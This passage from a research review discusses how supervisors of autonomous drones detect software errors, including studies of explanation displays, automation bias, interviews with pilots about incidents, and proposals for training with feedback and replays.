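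The researchers showed 90-second recordings of simulated missions to 78 online workers, who saw one recording each, and to seven people with drone experience, who saw all five. In one recording, the software misidentified an object as a person and the drone began to follow it. Of the online workers who saw this recording, 87.5 per cent understood what the drone was doing, but the group correctly answered only 23 per cent of the questions about the state of the mission, compared with 62.5 per cent for a recording in which a drone responded correctly to mist. Five of the seven people with drone experience also believed that a person was there.

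A message can tell people what a drone is doing without helping them notice that it is wrong. When only one event happened, about 80 per cent of the online workers looked at the video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 per cent reported watching both videos. Looking at the video didn't always show people whether the drone was right, since several who saw the false detection said that objects in the video were hard to recognise.

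More detail did not help online workers understand two simultaneous events. Of those who saw only short messages, 64 per cent understood both events, compared with 48 per cent of those who also saw the detailed boxes. If each recording had the same number of viewers, each group had about 16 people, so the difference is only two or three people.

The researchers conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but no participant watched a recording without explanations. People might have missed just as many errors, or more, with no message. The recordings also showed different events, and a false person may be harder to spot than real mist.

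Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend that when a drone acts on an uncertain detection, the display should direct the supervisor to the evidence and help them confirm or reject the detection. They hypothesize that this would work better than a confidence score, but did not test it. In the descent, such a display might put the suspect airspeed next to an independent estimate of speed from satellite positioning. The display would have to allow for wind, which makes the two speeds differ. The supervisor would then have a reason to be more or less confident, whereas with only a score they would have just the software's confidence to go on.

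The drawback of this advice is that checking takes time and a supervisor can't check every drone at once. Showing the evidence only when the software is unsure saves effort, but the supervisor then doesn't see it when the software is confident and wrong. In one of the recordings, the software was confident enough about both events to omit the detailed boxes, but one of the events had not happened. A better rule would also depend on how much harm an error could do. The researchers suggest giving priority to decisions that could jeopardise the mission, so that following a possible victim would get more explanation than slowing down for mist.

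A direct alert that a drone needs help is easier to notice. When one drone could not return safely, its status changed to show that it needed human control, and an icon blinked. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would take over. Such alerts reduce wrong acceptances only for failures that the software can detect.

### What pilots need at the moment of intervention

Grindley and colleagues interviewed nine pilots about real incidents, and the pilots often knew that something had changed before they knew why. One said that an automatic speed or height mode could do the opposite of what the pilot had asked for, so that "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". An aid that displays the software's current goal could prevent such mistaken overrides. In the unexpected descent, a line reading "descending to regain airspeed" would also show the supervisor which instrument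 to check.

The pilots had the opposite problem when a fault developed slowly. Warnings often appeared only after a reading had crossed a limit, so until then pilots had to remember earlier values to notice the drift. Grindley and colleagues recommend showing trends alongside current values, marking safe limits on the display, and warning pilots when data are old or incorrect. These changes should mainly reduce wrong acceptances, because they give pilots a reason to doubt a flight that otherwise looks normal.

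Several pilots missed being able to hear the aircraft, or had found its sound useful when they were close enough to hear it. Grindley and colleagues cite experiments in which sound helped pilots hold their speed, height and bank angle without visual instruments, though less well than the instruments did. They found no published research on whether sound from the aircraft helps remote pilots detect and solve problems.

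Some pilots could not fly their aircraft by hand and had to keep working through the automation when something failed. For them, overriding means giving the software a different instruction, such as a new altitude. A display that shows only "take over" would be of little use.

These recommendations come from memories of 18 incidents, and the researchers did not build or test the displays. Evidence from observed flights is also limited. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) compares flights within the pilot's sight with more autonomous flights beyond it. Certified pilots flew between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. Researchers recorded aircraft data and assessed the pilots through observation and surveys.

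The more autonomous flights lasted longer and kept closer to their planned waypoints, but were slower and less efficient. The researchers saw few differences in how well pilots kept to the track or understood the situation. They stress that they had few highly autonomous flights and a small group of similar pilots, so they could easily have missed a real difference. These were also regular test flights, which probably offered few chances to see a pilot accept or override a serious mistake.

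### Training and feedback

Grindley and colleagues also recommend training pilots on failures of different severity, and teaching them the cues that many incidents share instead of a fixed list of emergencies. A trainee might see an airspeed sensor drift by 5 knots, then by 20, and then fail completely. Such training seems sensible because pilots in the interviews often linked their distrust to not knowing how the automation worked, but the researchers did not test the training.

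No drone study covered here tests training or feedback while measuring decision confidence and accuracy together. Tatasciore and colleagues gave every participant feedback after each mission, so its effect is unknown. Horowitz and Kahn told people whether their practice answers were right, but did not compare them with people who received no feedback.

Real flights give supervisors one-sided feedback. Supervisors who wrongly accept a descent may soon see the aircraft get into trouble, but those who override a sound descent usually see it fly on safely and may conclude that the takeover saved it. Experience could therefore make supervisors more confident in their overrides without improving them. A simulator can correct this by replaying the event with the opposite decision, much as Jiang and colleagues compared a robot's progress with and without human intervention.

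A useful experiment would randomly assign supervisors to practise with or without these replays. Both groups would then face new events and rate their confidence in each decision to accept or override. The researcher should score overconfidence and the confidence-accuracy correlation separately, because telling supervisors that they are right 70 per cent of the time might lower all their ratings without teaching them which decisions are likely to be wrong.

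If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, a trainee who sees 20 realistic events will see about one failure, which is too few to learn from. Adding failures gives trainees more practice with them but may teach trainees to expect failures and so override too often in service. Trainers could tell trainees the real failure rate and finish with a long session at that rate. An experiment should also test supervisors under those conditions.
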